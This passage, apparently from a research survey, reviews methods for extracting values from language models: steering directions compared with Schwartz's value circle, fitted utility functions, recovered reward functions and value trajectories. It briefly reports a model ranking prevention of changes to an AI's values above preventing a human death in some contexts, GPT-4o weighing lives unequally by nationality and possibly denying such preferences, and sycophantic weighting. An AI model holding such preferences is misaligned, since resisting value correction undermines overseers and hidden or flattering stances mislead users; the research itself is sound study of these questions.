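A second test, which is harder to pass by luck, showed that steering changed most of the models' answers on a questionnaire that played no part in finding the direction. Yu and colleagues built a direction that runs from authority to care, chose the layer with the moral foundations questionnaire, and then gave the steered models Schwartz's questionnaire. Psychologists would expect universalism and benevolence to rise and tradition and conformity to fall. Each of these four changes occurred in 10 or 11 of the 14 models. On a question about political views, only 4 models moved in the expected liberal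 direction, and several instruction-tuned models barely moved at all. The steering did little general damage, since scores on a standard knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

### Testing the whole circle

Moral Foundations Theory says little about how far apart the foundations should be. Schwartz's circle makes a prediction for every pair of values, and Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested all of them at once. They used a version with 20 values, evenly spaced, so that each step around the circle is 360° / 20 = 18°. If *k* is the smallest number of steps between two values, the predicted similarity of their directions is:

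*T* = cos(18° × *k*)

| Pair of values | Steps | Angle | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for one's own group, concern for all people | 1 | 18° | 0.95 |
| Stimulation, power over others | 3 | 54° | 0.59 |
| Freedom of thought, power over others | 5 | 90° | 0 |
| Freedom of thought, tradition | 10 | 180° | −1 |

The data consist of 26,428 items, each with a question, an answer that appeals to a value and an answer that doesn't. Most come from a collection of arguments that people had already labelled with values. The human argument became the answer that appeals to a value, and a language model wrote the other, so the two answers also differ in the ways human and machine prose differ. To correct for this, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one, which removes anything they have in common. They also had a model paraphrase everything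 and got much the same results.

Twenty values make 190 pairs. For each method of finding directions, the researchers ranked the pairs by measured similarity and by predicted similarity, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. The last column shows how many percentage points more often the base model chose the value's answer when steered.

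| How the direction was found | Agreement, base model | Agreement, instruction-tuned | Steering gain, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| Trained to raise the right answer's probability | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| Trained on preferred and rejected answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| Raw activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |

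An agreement of 0.51 means that the directions roughly follow Schwartz's circle. The ordinary correlation is also 0.51, and squaring it suggests that Schwartz's predictions account for about a quarter of the variation in the measured similarities. A perfect score would be surprising, since the circle is only approximate in people too. Abootorabi and colleagues report a less than one in ten trillion chance of a result like this arising by chance, but their test treats the 190 pairs as independent, which they aren't, because each direction appears in 19 of them.

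Part of the circle may come from the labels, which are human judgments about which values belong together, rather than from the model. The collection's 9,324 arguments became about 25,500 items, so an average argument counts towards nearly three values. If annotators often gave the same argument both benevolence and universalism, the two directions would look alike because they came from overlapping texts. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single label, which then made up about half the data, agreement fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for the best method and from 0.22 to 0.12 for the raw activations. The researchers attribute some of the drop to the change of sample. The directions found from activations still did far better than the trained ones.

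Within a model family, larger models did better. With difference in means, agreement rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter one. Comparisons between families are less reliable. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports 0.37 in one table and 0.50 in another for what appears to be the same method, so I would not read much into a difference of 0.1.

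Abootorabi and colleagues also compared the two groups of moral foundations and found that directions within a group were slightly more similar than directions across groups, by about 0.04 to 0.10 in cosine similarity. Yu and colleagues found no such grouping. The two results may not conflict, because Abootorabi and colleagues used the revised theory and counted proportionality as a binding foundation, while Yu and colleagues treated fairness as a single foundation. If models represent fairness largely as people getting what they deserve under the rules, its closeness to authority is less surprising.

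### Why steering can work without the structure

The trained directions in the table steer the 9-billion-parameter model nearly as well as the others, but they barely reproduce the circle. Difference in means computes directions from the model's activations, so values that the model represents similarly get similar directions. A trained direction only has to change the model's answer. Many directions can do that, so two similar values can have dissimilar trained directions.

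Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The model picks the answer that appeals to a value whenever the first number is high enough, and the second number records which value the text is about. Difference in means might give (2, 3) for benevolence and (2, −3) for power. Their cosine is −0.38, so they point in broadly opposite directions, as Schwartz would predict. Suppose instead that a direction is trained for each value, and that it succeeds if it adds 2 to the first number. The second number doesn't affect success, so training leaves it where it started. Benevolence could end up as (2, 1) and power as (2, 1.5). Both directions steer the model perfectly, but their cosine is 0.98, so they no longer show that the two values are opposed.

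The difference shows up when researchers steer towards one value and measure the others. Steering towards caring should also raise concern for all people and lower power over others. Abootorabi and colleagues measured these effects for all 380 ordered pairs, correcting for differences in how strongly each direction steers and how easily each value moves. With directions found from activations, the effect tended to shrink and then reverse as the values got farther apart on the circle. With trained directions, there was little such pattern on Qwen, and on Llama it was reversed. This is partly a consequence of the geometry, since adding similar vectors has similar effects. But the structure matters in practice, because someone who extracted "benevolence" by training for the right answers could end up with a vector that also raises power, and testing only benevolence would not reveal this.

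Trained directions worked better on some models than on others. On Llama-3.1-8B, they gained 6 to 8 points, while three of the four activation-based methods gained 17 to 20.

### What instruction tuning changes

On Qwen3.5-9B, every method's agreement with the circle fell after instruction tuning. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that this tuning moves a model away from the structure it learned from text. If so, that is a reason to extract values from base models, even though the public mostly uses tuned ones.

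However, this evidence comes from one model, and the results of Yu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on who did the training. In Qwen2.5-7B, tuning narrowed the gap between moral and non-moral posts for all five foundations. In Llama-3.1-8B it widened the gap for care by 0.35 standard deviations, and in Mistral-7B it widened the gap for sanctity by 0.25. Tuning also made Llama's directions more consistent. In the base model, the direction was reversed in 33% of layers, so that moral posts scored below non-moral ones, but after tuning this happened in only 4%. The two teams measured different things, and a model could separate moral posts more clearly while arranging its values less like Schwartz's circle. Still, the weakening may be specific to Qwen models rather than a general effect of instruction tuning. Han and colleagues' shared axes, which roughly reproduced the circle,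 came from a tuned model.

Both teams agree that base models already have this structure. It therefore comes from learning to predict text rather than from being trained to behave well.

### From descriptions to events and decisions

A direction could respond to abstract discussion of courage but not to a description of a courageous act. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *BACH-V*, using six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and ten values, including equality, curiosity, courage and rest. They trained linear probes only on abstract descriptions, such as an explanation of what patriotism means. GPT-4o had scored every word in these descriptions from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. They then applied the probes to stories about concrete events and to the reasoning a model produced while making a decision.

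The probes carried over to new texts. In all six models, texts about a value generally scored higher on that value's probe than on the other nine. The curiosity probe, for instance, should respond to a story about children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, even though the word "curiosity" never appears. This makes it less likely that the probes had only learned a list of words. The relevance scores came from GPT-4o and the later checks from three other language models, so the curiosity probe detects what language models rate as curiosity.

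Steering along the probes' directions changed whether a model judged an event relevant to a value and which of two actions it chose, but not its judgments of the abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors. Another possible explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that the models were already almost certain about the abstract descriptions, while the researchers had removed near-certain cases from the other two tests. A push that moves a probability from 50% to 73% moves one of 99% only to 99.6%, so the same push could have a large effect in those two tests and almost none on the abstract descriptions.

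La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, found a direction that would be easy to mistake for a value. They asked eight models to act as a named person, such as Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and can return all of it, half or none. The prompt first described an unrelated good, bad or neutral thing the person had once done. Gemma 2 9B was 15 percentage points more likely to choose the most moral option after a good deed than after a bad one, though in other models the effect was small or absent.

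The difference in activations between good and neutral histories gave a direction for the person's past conduct. Adding it to a prompt with a neutral history raised the probability of the moral choice by up to 17 percentage points. A direction made from pleasant events with no moral content usually had a weaker effect, so pleasantness alone does not explain the result. But the conduct direction represents what kind of person is acting, not how good an outcome is. A value extractor that picked up this direction by accident could score the same act, such as returning €30, higher when the person had once helped a neighbour.

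For seven of the eight models, La Cava and Tagarelli chose to steer at a layer other than the one where the direction best distinguished good histories from neutral ones. Researchers often choose a layer by how well they can read a concept there, as Abootorabi and colleagues did. The value direction they find at that layer may influence the model's choices less than one from a layer where the value is harder to read.

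### From a map to a ranking

A function that ranks outcomes has to distinguish good from bad, and some of these directions may not. Yu and colleagues' care vignettes describe people being cruel. Some of the features that line up with the care direction are for atrocities and mass suffering, and one of the passages that activates them is about rabbits being eaten alive by maggots. A high score on such a direction probably means that a text concerns suffering, whether someone is causing it or relieving it. A function that ranked outcomes by this score alone might therefore place a massacre above an uneventful afternoon. Zhang and colleagues' probes also measure whether a text is relevant to a value. The directions in *Steering Geometry* are better suited to ranking, because they are based on comparing an answer that appeals to a value with one that doesn't.

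Ranking options also requires weights. Suppose two sisters must choose between the family's annual feast and a trip abroad. On a scale from 0 to 10, the feast scores 8 for tradition and 2 for stimulation, and the trip scores 1 and 9. The older sister gives tradition a weight of 0.7 and stimulation 0.3, so the feast gets 6.2 and the trip 3.4. The younger sister reverses the weights, so the feast gets 3.8 and the trip 6.6. They agree about what tradition and stimulation are, and that the two tend to conflict. Schwartz's circle fits both sisters equally well, so, like any geometry of values, it can't determine how much weight each value should get.

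Preparing the directions also removes information that might have helped. Yu and colleagues scale every direction to the same length, and so do Abootorabi and colleagues when they compare theirs. The original lengths would be poor measures of how much each value matters anyway. A direction is long when two sets of texts produce very different activations, so the direction for sanctity could be long because texts about sanctity use distinctive words, even if sanctity matters no more than other values. Subtracting the average of all 20 directions removes the contrast between human and machine prose, but it would also remove any general sense of "worth having" that the values share.

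Schwartz's research offers a way to look for weights. Individuals differ widely in their priorities, but according to *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values*, the average priorities of most societal groups follow a similar order. Researchers could check whether a model's estimate of how much people care about each value reproduces that order, and whether it shifts correctly for a monk or a gambler. But this order would rank values only in general, and the sisters' decision depends on how much tradition is at stake in this feast and how much stimulation in this trip. Finding that out requires having a model compare whole outcomes, as in the experiments described in "Utility and reward functions recovered from language models".

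## Utility and reward functions recovered from language models

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between the feast and the trip abroad, which a set of value directions can't rank. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's answers.

### From choices to numbers

The 500 outcomes were short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. The researchers showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each prompt ten times and also swapped the order of the options. The swap matters because an undecided model often picks the same letter every time. If it answers "A" ten times in each order, each outcome is chosen 10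 times out of 20, which counts as indifference.

Models sometimes waver, so Mazeika and colleagues used a random-utility model. It treats the utility of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then:

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ converts a gap of 0 into a probability of 50% and a gap of 1 into 84%. Suppose the discovery of a new species in the Amazon has a μ of 1.0 and a σ of 0.6, and a famous athlete's world record has a μ of 0.2 and a σ of 0.8. The difference in μ is 0.8, and dividing it by √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 gives a gap of 0.8. Φ(0.8) is about 0.79, so the model should choose the new species 79% of the time.

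To fit the utility function to the model's choices, a program adjusts every μ and σ until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the observed ones. If the model also prefers the world record to a kayak 73% of the time, a μ of −0.5 and a σ of 0.8 would fit the kayak. The function then predicts that the model will choose the new species over the kayak 93% of the time, although nobody has asked it to compare the two. If the model usually chose the kayak over the new species instead, its preferences would be circular, and no utility function would fit them well.

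The sizes of the gaps between utilities depend entirely on how consistently the model chooses one outcome over another. If it chooses the same outcome 20 times out of 20, the gap could be 3 or 30, and only comparisons with outcomes in between can narrow it down. This is an odd way to measure how much better one outcome is than another, since a person might always choose £11 over £10 and still care little about the difference.

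### Coherence and scale

More capable models had more decisive preferences, and the fitted functions predicted their choices more accurately. The probability of a circular preference among three random outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models.

Mazeika and colleagues added gambles to the list of outcomes to test whether the gaps between utilities measure anything beyond how much a model wavers. A 50% chance of $100, for example, should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. The average error shrank as models became more capable, even for gambles whose odds a model had to estimate itself, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. Large models' utilities therefore behave somewhat like the nurse's, which had to guide her choice under uncertainty.

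The researchers also looked for utilities inside the models by training linear probes to predict each outcome's μ and σ from the model's activations while it read the description. In larger models, and at later layers, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted numbers. The activations therefore contain this information in a simple form, but, as with any probe, this doesn't show that the model uses it to choose. The researchers did not try steering the models along the probes' directions.

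The utilities of different models also became more similar with scale. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. If they are right, the utility functions may partly reflect the average attitudes of the people who wrote that text.

### Whose preferences these are

These utilities represent the preferences of the model, or at least of the Assistant character that answers the questions, because the prompt asks what the model would prefer, not what people want. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve for each country, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Few people would accept either result as an account of human values, and GPT-4o may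 deny such preferences when asked directly.

Because of the logarithm, these exchange rates are sensitive to errors in *b*. If *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is estimated to be 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life equals about ten American lives (e^2.3). If the true difference in *b* is 1.4, the rate drops to about four.

The same method could measure how a model represents people's preferences if the question were changed to which outcome most people would prefer. Two experiments in *Utility Engineering* come close to this. In one, Llama 3.3 70B answered as various American politicians, after prompts as simple as "You are Joe Biden". The utilities it produced as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it produced as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 with those it produced as Donald Trump. One model can evidently produce several utility functions, and its usual one is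 only the default when the prompt doesn't specify a person.

The other experiment simulated a citizens' assembly. For each question, the same Llama model played six citizens with ages, jobs and incomes from US census data, and each citizen voted. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to choose each option as often as the assembly did. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open-ended questions, it picked its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before training, so the training mostly preserved any link between its utilities and its free answers.

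The test questions were new pairs, but they apparently drew on the same 373 outcomes as the training questions. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions, so the model could have done well by learning a new score for each one. The researchers also partly invented the assembly. They made half the citizens Democrats and half Republicans on average, and instructed the Democrats not to be far left and the Republicans not to be moderate.

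If researchers used the method to estimate people's preferences, they could check the model's estimates by surveying people with the same questions, whereas they have no outside standard for a model's own preferences. But a 60% preference, like an average across authors, wouldn't show whether everyone is slightly unsure or people firmly disagree.

A group's choices may not fit a utility function. Suppose three neighbours vote on what to do with an empty plot. The first prefers a park, then a library, then a car park. The second prefers the library, then the car park, then the park, and the third prefers the car park, then the park, then the library. Each neighbour's preferences are consistent, but by two votes to one the park beats the library, the library beats the car park and the car park beats the park.

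The new question would also raise the problem of predicted approval again, so it would have to specify what people know, such as whether the town's residents have heard about the lead in their water. Researchers could train one probe on the model's answers about people and another on its own choices. If the two probes pointed in the same direction, the model might not represent its own preferences separately from its predictions of what people prefer.

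### Outcomes the function has never seen

A fitted utility function of this kind is a list with one μ and one σ per outcome. It can predict preferences for new pairings of listed outcomes, but it doesn't give a utility for unlisted ones. If the list includes a kayak, for example, the function doesn't determine the utility of a kayak with a small leak. A function used for alignment would have to assign utilities to new outcomes all the time.

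In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to better and worse versions of the same outcome. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. One ladder might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps, and 100 ladders passed.

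Each model then compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per statement. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and statement. If a model's values are coherent, a better step should never win less often than a worse one against the same statement. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produces 3,000 curves, and its strict monotonicity is the percentage of them that never fall.

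| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5's by almost nine points. The smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning beat the standard one without it. Larger models did not always score higher, since Mini beat the standard model both with and without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model without a reasoning mode, scored 60.0%.

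Unclear ladders are unlikely to explain the failures, because models that compared two steps of the same ladder directly chose the better one 97% of the time on average. A model may therefore prefer the fifth generator to the fourth but choose the fourth more often over another outcome, such as a pay rise. No set of utilities can produce that pattern if every outcome has the same σ.

But under strict monotonicity, a drop from ten wins at one step to nine at the next is enough to fail a curve, while a flat curve passes. For example, a model that prefers world peace to every version of the generator passes with seven win rates of zero. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had notably flat average curves, so its score may partly reflect ignoring the differences between steps. Most of the failures are small dips in a rising curve. The closest curve that never reverses direction explained 93% of the variation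 on average, and for 95% of ladders, a step's position helped to predict choices the researchers had held back.

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that *Utility Engineering* overstated how coherent models are. The two results are compatible if models can reliably tell much better options from much worse ones but not options of similar value. A utility function extracted from their choices could then distinguish a good plan from a terrible one, but it might often pick the worse of two good plans.

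They also found less monotonicity for religion and personal freedom than for life and species, and suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. This would show where extraction is likely to fail. However, the final set has only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

### The same outcomes in another context

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities barely changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or put pages of computer code before them. None of these changes gave the model a different task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five models with 50 outcomes. In four versions, the models were supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and a fifth version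 had no such context.

The general order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The amount of money a model would exchange for a human life typically varied by a factor of about 1.9. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for none of the regions when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when it had no context.

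The version without a context differed from the rest more than any other version except the Reddit one. The standard prompt, which gives no context, therefore measures preferences in one unusual setting.

Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether a context changes the model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user wants. A third explanation is that a request for a Reddit post leads the model to answer like people on Reddit. The answers would then reflect a particular group of writers, and a researcher who wanted human values would have to choose which group to ask for.

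### Preferences that don't motivate

If the fitted utilities reflect a model's motivation, the model should put more effort into achieving outcomes with higher utility. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was judged the best. The model had ranked this outcome high in some cases and low in others. Three AI judges compared the results without knowing which outcome had been offered for each.

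In Zhou and Ackerman's study, the work models did for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because their work won 76.8% of comparisons when they were simply urged to make an effort. They also did worse than usual when the reward was something generally harmful. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that the largest models chose their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. But those questions require the model to state a choice, while Zhou and Ackerman measured the work it does when the preferred outcome is only a reward.

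The result is reassuring for anyone worried that GPT-4o might act on its exchange rates between nationalities, though the researchers did not test the most advanced models. It is less of a problem for extracting human values, because a model can contain a record of those values without being motivated by them. But the result weakens the claim that forced choices reveal a model's goals, and it doesn't establish what they reveal instead.

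### A reward function in the output probabilities

Another approach treats writing as a series of actions and infers the reward that would explain them, without asking questions about outcomes. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) observes that the reward is the only missing part of this setup, because writing has no equivalent of winning a game.

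Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, show that any model trained to predict text already contains such a reward. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be how good it is to write token *a* after text *s*, including everything that follows. The derivation assumes that writers choose better tokens more often, in the same way as the tea drinker chose her drink:

P(*a* | *s*) = e^(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/α) / Σ_b e^(*Q*(*s*, *b*)/α)

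The sum covers every possible next token *b*, and α sets how loosely the choices follow *Q*. A language model uses the same formula to convert its logits, one number for each possible next token, into probabilities. Training adjusts the logits to make the real text as probable as possible, and one standard form of inverse reinforcement learning adjusts *Q* for the same purpose. The logits are therefore a valid solution for *Q*.

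To get the reward for a single token, Li and colleagues subtract the value of the position it leads to, *s*′:

*r*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*′), where *V*(*s*) = α ln Σ_b e^(*Q*(*s*, *b*)/α)

When the rewards for a whole reply are added up, every *V* cancels except the first:

total reward = α ln P(reply | prompt) + *V*(prompt)

*V*(prompt) is the same for every reply to a prompt, so the reward ranks those replies by probability. Suppose a woman writes that her father has died. A model might give "I'm so sorry for your loss" a probability of 0.02, and a reply that mentions how he taught her to sail a probability of 0.001. With α = 1, the first reply scores ln(0.02/0.001) ≈ 3.0 points higher. Longer replies also tend to score lower, since each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

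The step from probability to reward assumes that the people who wrote the training text did so nearly optimally according to some true reward. This assumption supplies the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. It is reasonable for careful solutions to maths problems, but much less so for the internet, where people write spam and repeat clichés. The recovered reward would rate a common insult or a popular fallacy highly, although *LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on the derivation, describes it as a measure of the data's logical consistency. Of the four things that could be mistaken for human values, this reward is closest to the author average.

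Even under that assumption, the rewards for individual tokens are partly arbitrary. Adding 5 to all the logits at one point in a text changes none of the probabilities, but it moves 5 points of reward from the token before that point to the token after it. Li and colleagues accept that the true reward can't be recovered, but they prove that if a model's log-probabilities are close to those of the people who wrote its training text, it will compare two replies to the same prompt much as the true reward would.

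The reward function recovered from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the better of two replies 70.2% of the time on RM-Bench, a test for reward models. The best of four reward models trained on preference data scored 70.1%, and other methods that used the same Qwen model without extra training scored between 44% and 65%. The recovered reward's accuracy varied widely, from 91.2% on safety questions to 53.2% on coding questions and 49.4% on the pairs that the benchmark classes as hard. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained as an assistant after it was trained to predict text, so the good results may come partly from that later training.

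Li and colleagues then trained a maths model to maximise its own reward, and its average on five tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. They explain this by the way small errors accumulate when a model imitates text token by token. In their bounds, the loss grows with the square of the reply's length for imitation but only in proportion to the length after this training. The gain may not carry over to values. Maximising this reward pushes a model towards its most probable reply. In maths that reply may often be correct, but on a moral question it would be whatever people most often write. Li and colleagues themselves warn that the method could amplify a model's biases. ("How accurate and robust the extraction would have to be" covers what happens when a system pushes a learned reward too far.)

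As with the simulated politicians, the reward also depends on the standards specified in the prompt. With an instruction to judge as an academic, it matched 76.9% of the preferences in an academic dataset, but with an instruction suited to literature and art, it matched only 32.0% of them.

### Rewards from comparing two models

Comparing probabilities before and after preference training removes some of the advantage that common replies have. Suppose this training raises the probability of the stock condolence from 0.020 to 0.022 and that of the personal reply about sailing from 0.001 to 0.004. The logarithms of the ratios are 0.1 and 1.4, so the personal reply now scores higher, although it is still less probable. This score recovers the raters' taste, which is a form of predicted approval.

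*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. The two groups of reward models had different value biases, and scores calculated from differences in the underlying models' log-probabilities showed the same biases. Training on human preferences had not removed the biases from pretraining, so a reward model is an imperfect record of its raters' values.

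*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to models trained to avoid toxic language. This is a good test because researchers know roughly what the training rewarded. The recovered reward functions predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy. But toxicity is a single, fairly visible property, and researchers have no similar reference for checking a reward function meant to represent human values as a whole.

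The vocabulary of this field makes it easy to mistake other quantities for values. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons that predict "value", meaning the probability that the model will eventually reach a correct answer. Such neurons would represent something like the model's confidence.

### Measuring a trade-off directly

Neither utilities for whole outcomes nor rewards for whole replies show how much each value contributed. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, estimate those weights for one familiar conflict, between honesty and kindness. They use a model of polite speech that psychologists had already fitted to people. Someone has baked a cake and asks a friend what she thought of it. The friend would give it one star out of five, and chooses what to say by its total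 utility:

*U* = ω_inf *U*_inf + ω_soc *U*_soc + ω_pre *U*_pre

*U*_inf is the logarithm of the probability that the baker will infer the true rating. *U*_soc is the number of stars he will infer on average. *U*_pre is how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the friend wants to project. The ω's are their weights.

Leaving out the third term, suppose that "terrible" would make the baker 80% sure of one star and lead him to expect 1.2 stars on average. For "not amazing" the figures are 30% and 2.3, and for "amazing" 1% and 4.8. The best remark then depends on the weights:

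| Weights (informing, kindness) | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | **0.20** | −0.15 | −1.78 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.49 | **0.55** | 0.10 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.60 | **2.92** |

Murthy and colleagues gave language models many such scenes with eight possible remarks and worked out which weights best explained the choices. For models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the weights shifted toward appearing informative when the models reasoned before answering. Instructions to be informative or kind moved the weights in the expected directions, but much further than they move people's weights. When the models were told to make someone feel good, their choices put heavy weight on appearing kind and little on informing the listener or on the listener's feelings. The researchers had predicted this pattern for sycophancy.

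They also followed two open models through preference training. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data. This agrees with the finding that reward models inherit biases from the models they start from.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to what extraction needs, because it produces weights that people can read and compare with human ones. But researchers must choose the values and the possible remarks beforehand, so it can't discover a value that nobody thought to include. A version for the sisters' feast would need its own account of what tradition and stimulation contribute to a holiday.

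The experiment also comes close to separating a model's own preferences from its view of people's preferences. In one version, the model predicts what the speaker in the scene would be most likely to say. In a second it takes the speaker's place, and in a third it acts as an assistant. Different weights in the first two versions would suggest that the model distinguishes between how people trade off honesty and kindness and how it would do so itself. However, the main results average over all three versions, and the published prompt for the first blurs the distinction by using the words "you would say" in its closing request.

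## Value trajectories: representing how values change

A set of weights for honesty and kindness that fits people today may not fit their grandchildren, and an AI that kept acting on it would preserve today's mistakes. The article *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence what to value. They might have chosen personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. A present-day list of liberal democratic values might look just as regrettable in a million years.

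*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that values could freeze even without a superintelligence. Chatbots learn from text and ratings that contain present-day moral blind spots, and they influence their users' opinions. If those users then supply the text and ratings for the next chatbots, the blind spots are reinforced. The paper calls this value lock-in. Societies have corrected some of their errors, as they did when they abolished slavery, but nothing would make a system built on a snapshot of present values follow such a correction.

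A snapshot of one person's values is unreliable too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people's preferences shift with hunger, age and the wording of a question. For instance, people look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. If the assistant relied on a record of her values from one of those moments, whether it should refuse or help would depend on which moment the record came from.

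### Three kinds of trajectory

A value trajectory could be any of three things, which attitudes to eating meat in an imaginary country can illustrate:

- The historical trajectory is the path that values actually took. In 2000, 5% of people thought it wrong to eat meat, and by 2025 12% did.
- An influenced trajectory is the path that values would take under particular influences. The figure might reach 30% by 2040 if AI assistants suggested vegetarian recipes by default, or fall to 8% if meat producers paid them to suggest steak.
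- The endorsed trajectory is the path that values would take if people learned and reflected in ways they approve of. They might visit farms and slaughterhouses, hear the best arguments on each side and take their time. The figure might end up at 70%, or at 3%.

Knowing one of these trajectories is not enough to work out the others. Even perfect surveys that measured the 5% and the 12% wouldn't show whether good arguments or clever advertising had changed people's minds. Each kind also needs its own mathematics.

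### A path in value space

If a point represents a society's values at one time, a series of points represents how those values change. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) places 40 countries on a map with two axes, using the World Values Survey, in which people around the world answer the same questions every few years. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from concern with economic and physical security to self-expression, which covers tolerance, gender equality and participation in public life.

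Suppose three surveys put a country at (0, 0), (0.3, 0) and (0.1, 0.05). Four measures describe its path:

- Step length is the distance between one survey and the next. The steps are 0.3 and √(0.2² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.206, so the whole path is 0.506 long.
- Net displacement is the straight-line distance from the first point to the last, √(0.1² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.112.
- Straightness is net displacement divided by path length, 0.112 / 0.506 ≈ 0.22. A path that never bends has a straightness of 1.
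- The turn angle is the change of direction between two steps, where 0° means going straight on and 180° means doubling back exactly. Its cosine here is −0.2 / 0.206 ≈ −0.97, so the angle is about 166°.

The country's trajectory is a reversal, because its values moved in one direction and then most of the way back. Comparing only the first and last surveys would miss more than three quarters of the movement.

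Real paths are harder to classify because every point is an estimate from a sample of people. Daryani and her colleagues resampled the respondents to see how much each country's straightness might vary, and left 20 of the 40 countries unclassified. A path's shape also depends on the choice of axes. Vietnam's path looked like a reversal on this map but was almost straight, with a straightness of 0.97, when they recalculated it with another index of the same broad values. A path extracted from a language model would be just as sensitive to the choice of value directions.

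Researchers can measure how one person's values change by correlating the person's ranking of them at two dates. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) reports that the lowest such correlation in the long-running human studies it draws on was 0.59, between the ages of 20 and 24. It also found a correlation of only 0.05 between the values ChatGPT expressed in an ordinary chat and in a file of C++ code. Researchers who want to extract a path through time therefore have to keep everything except the date constant, or the effect of the format could hide decades of real change.

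### Asking models about the past

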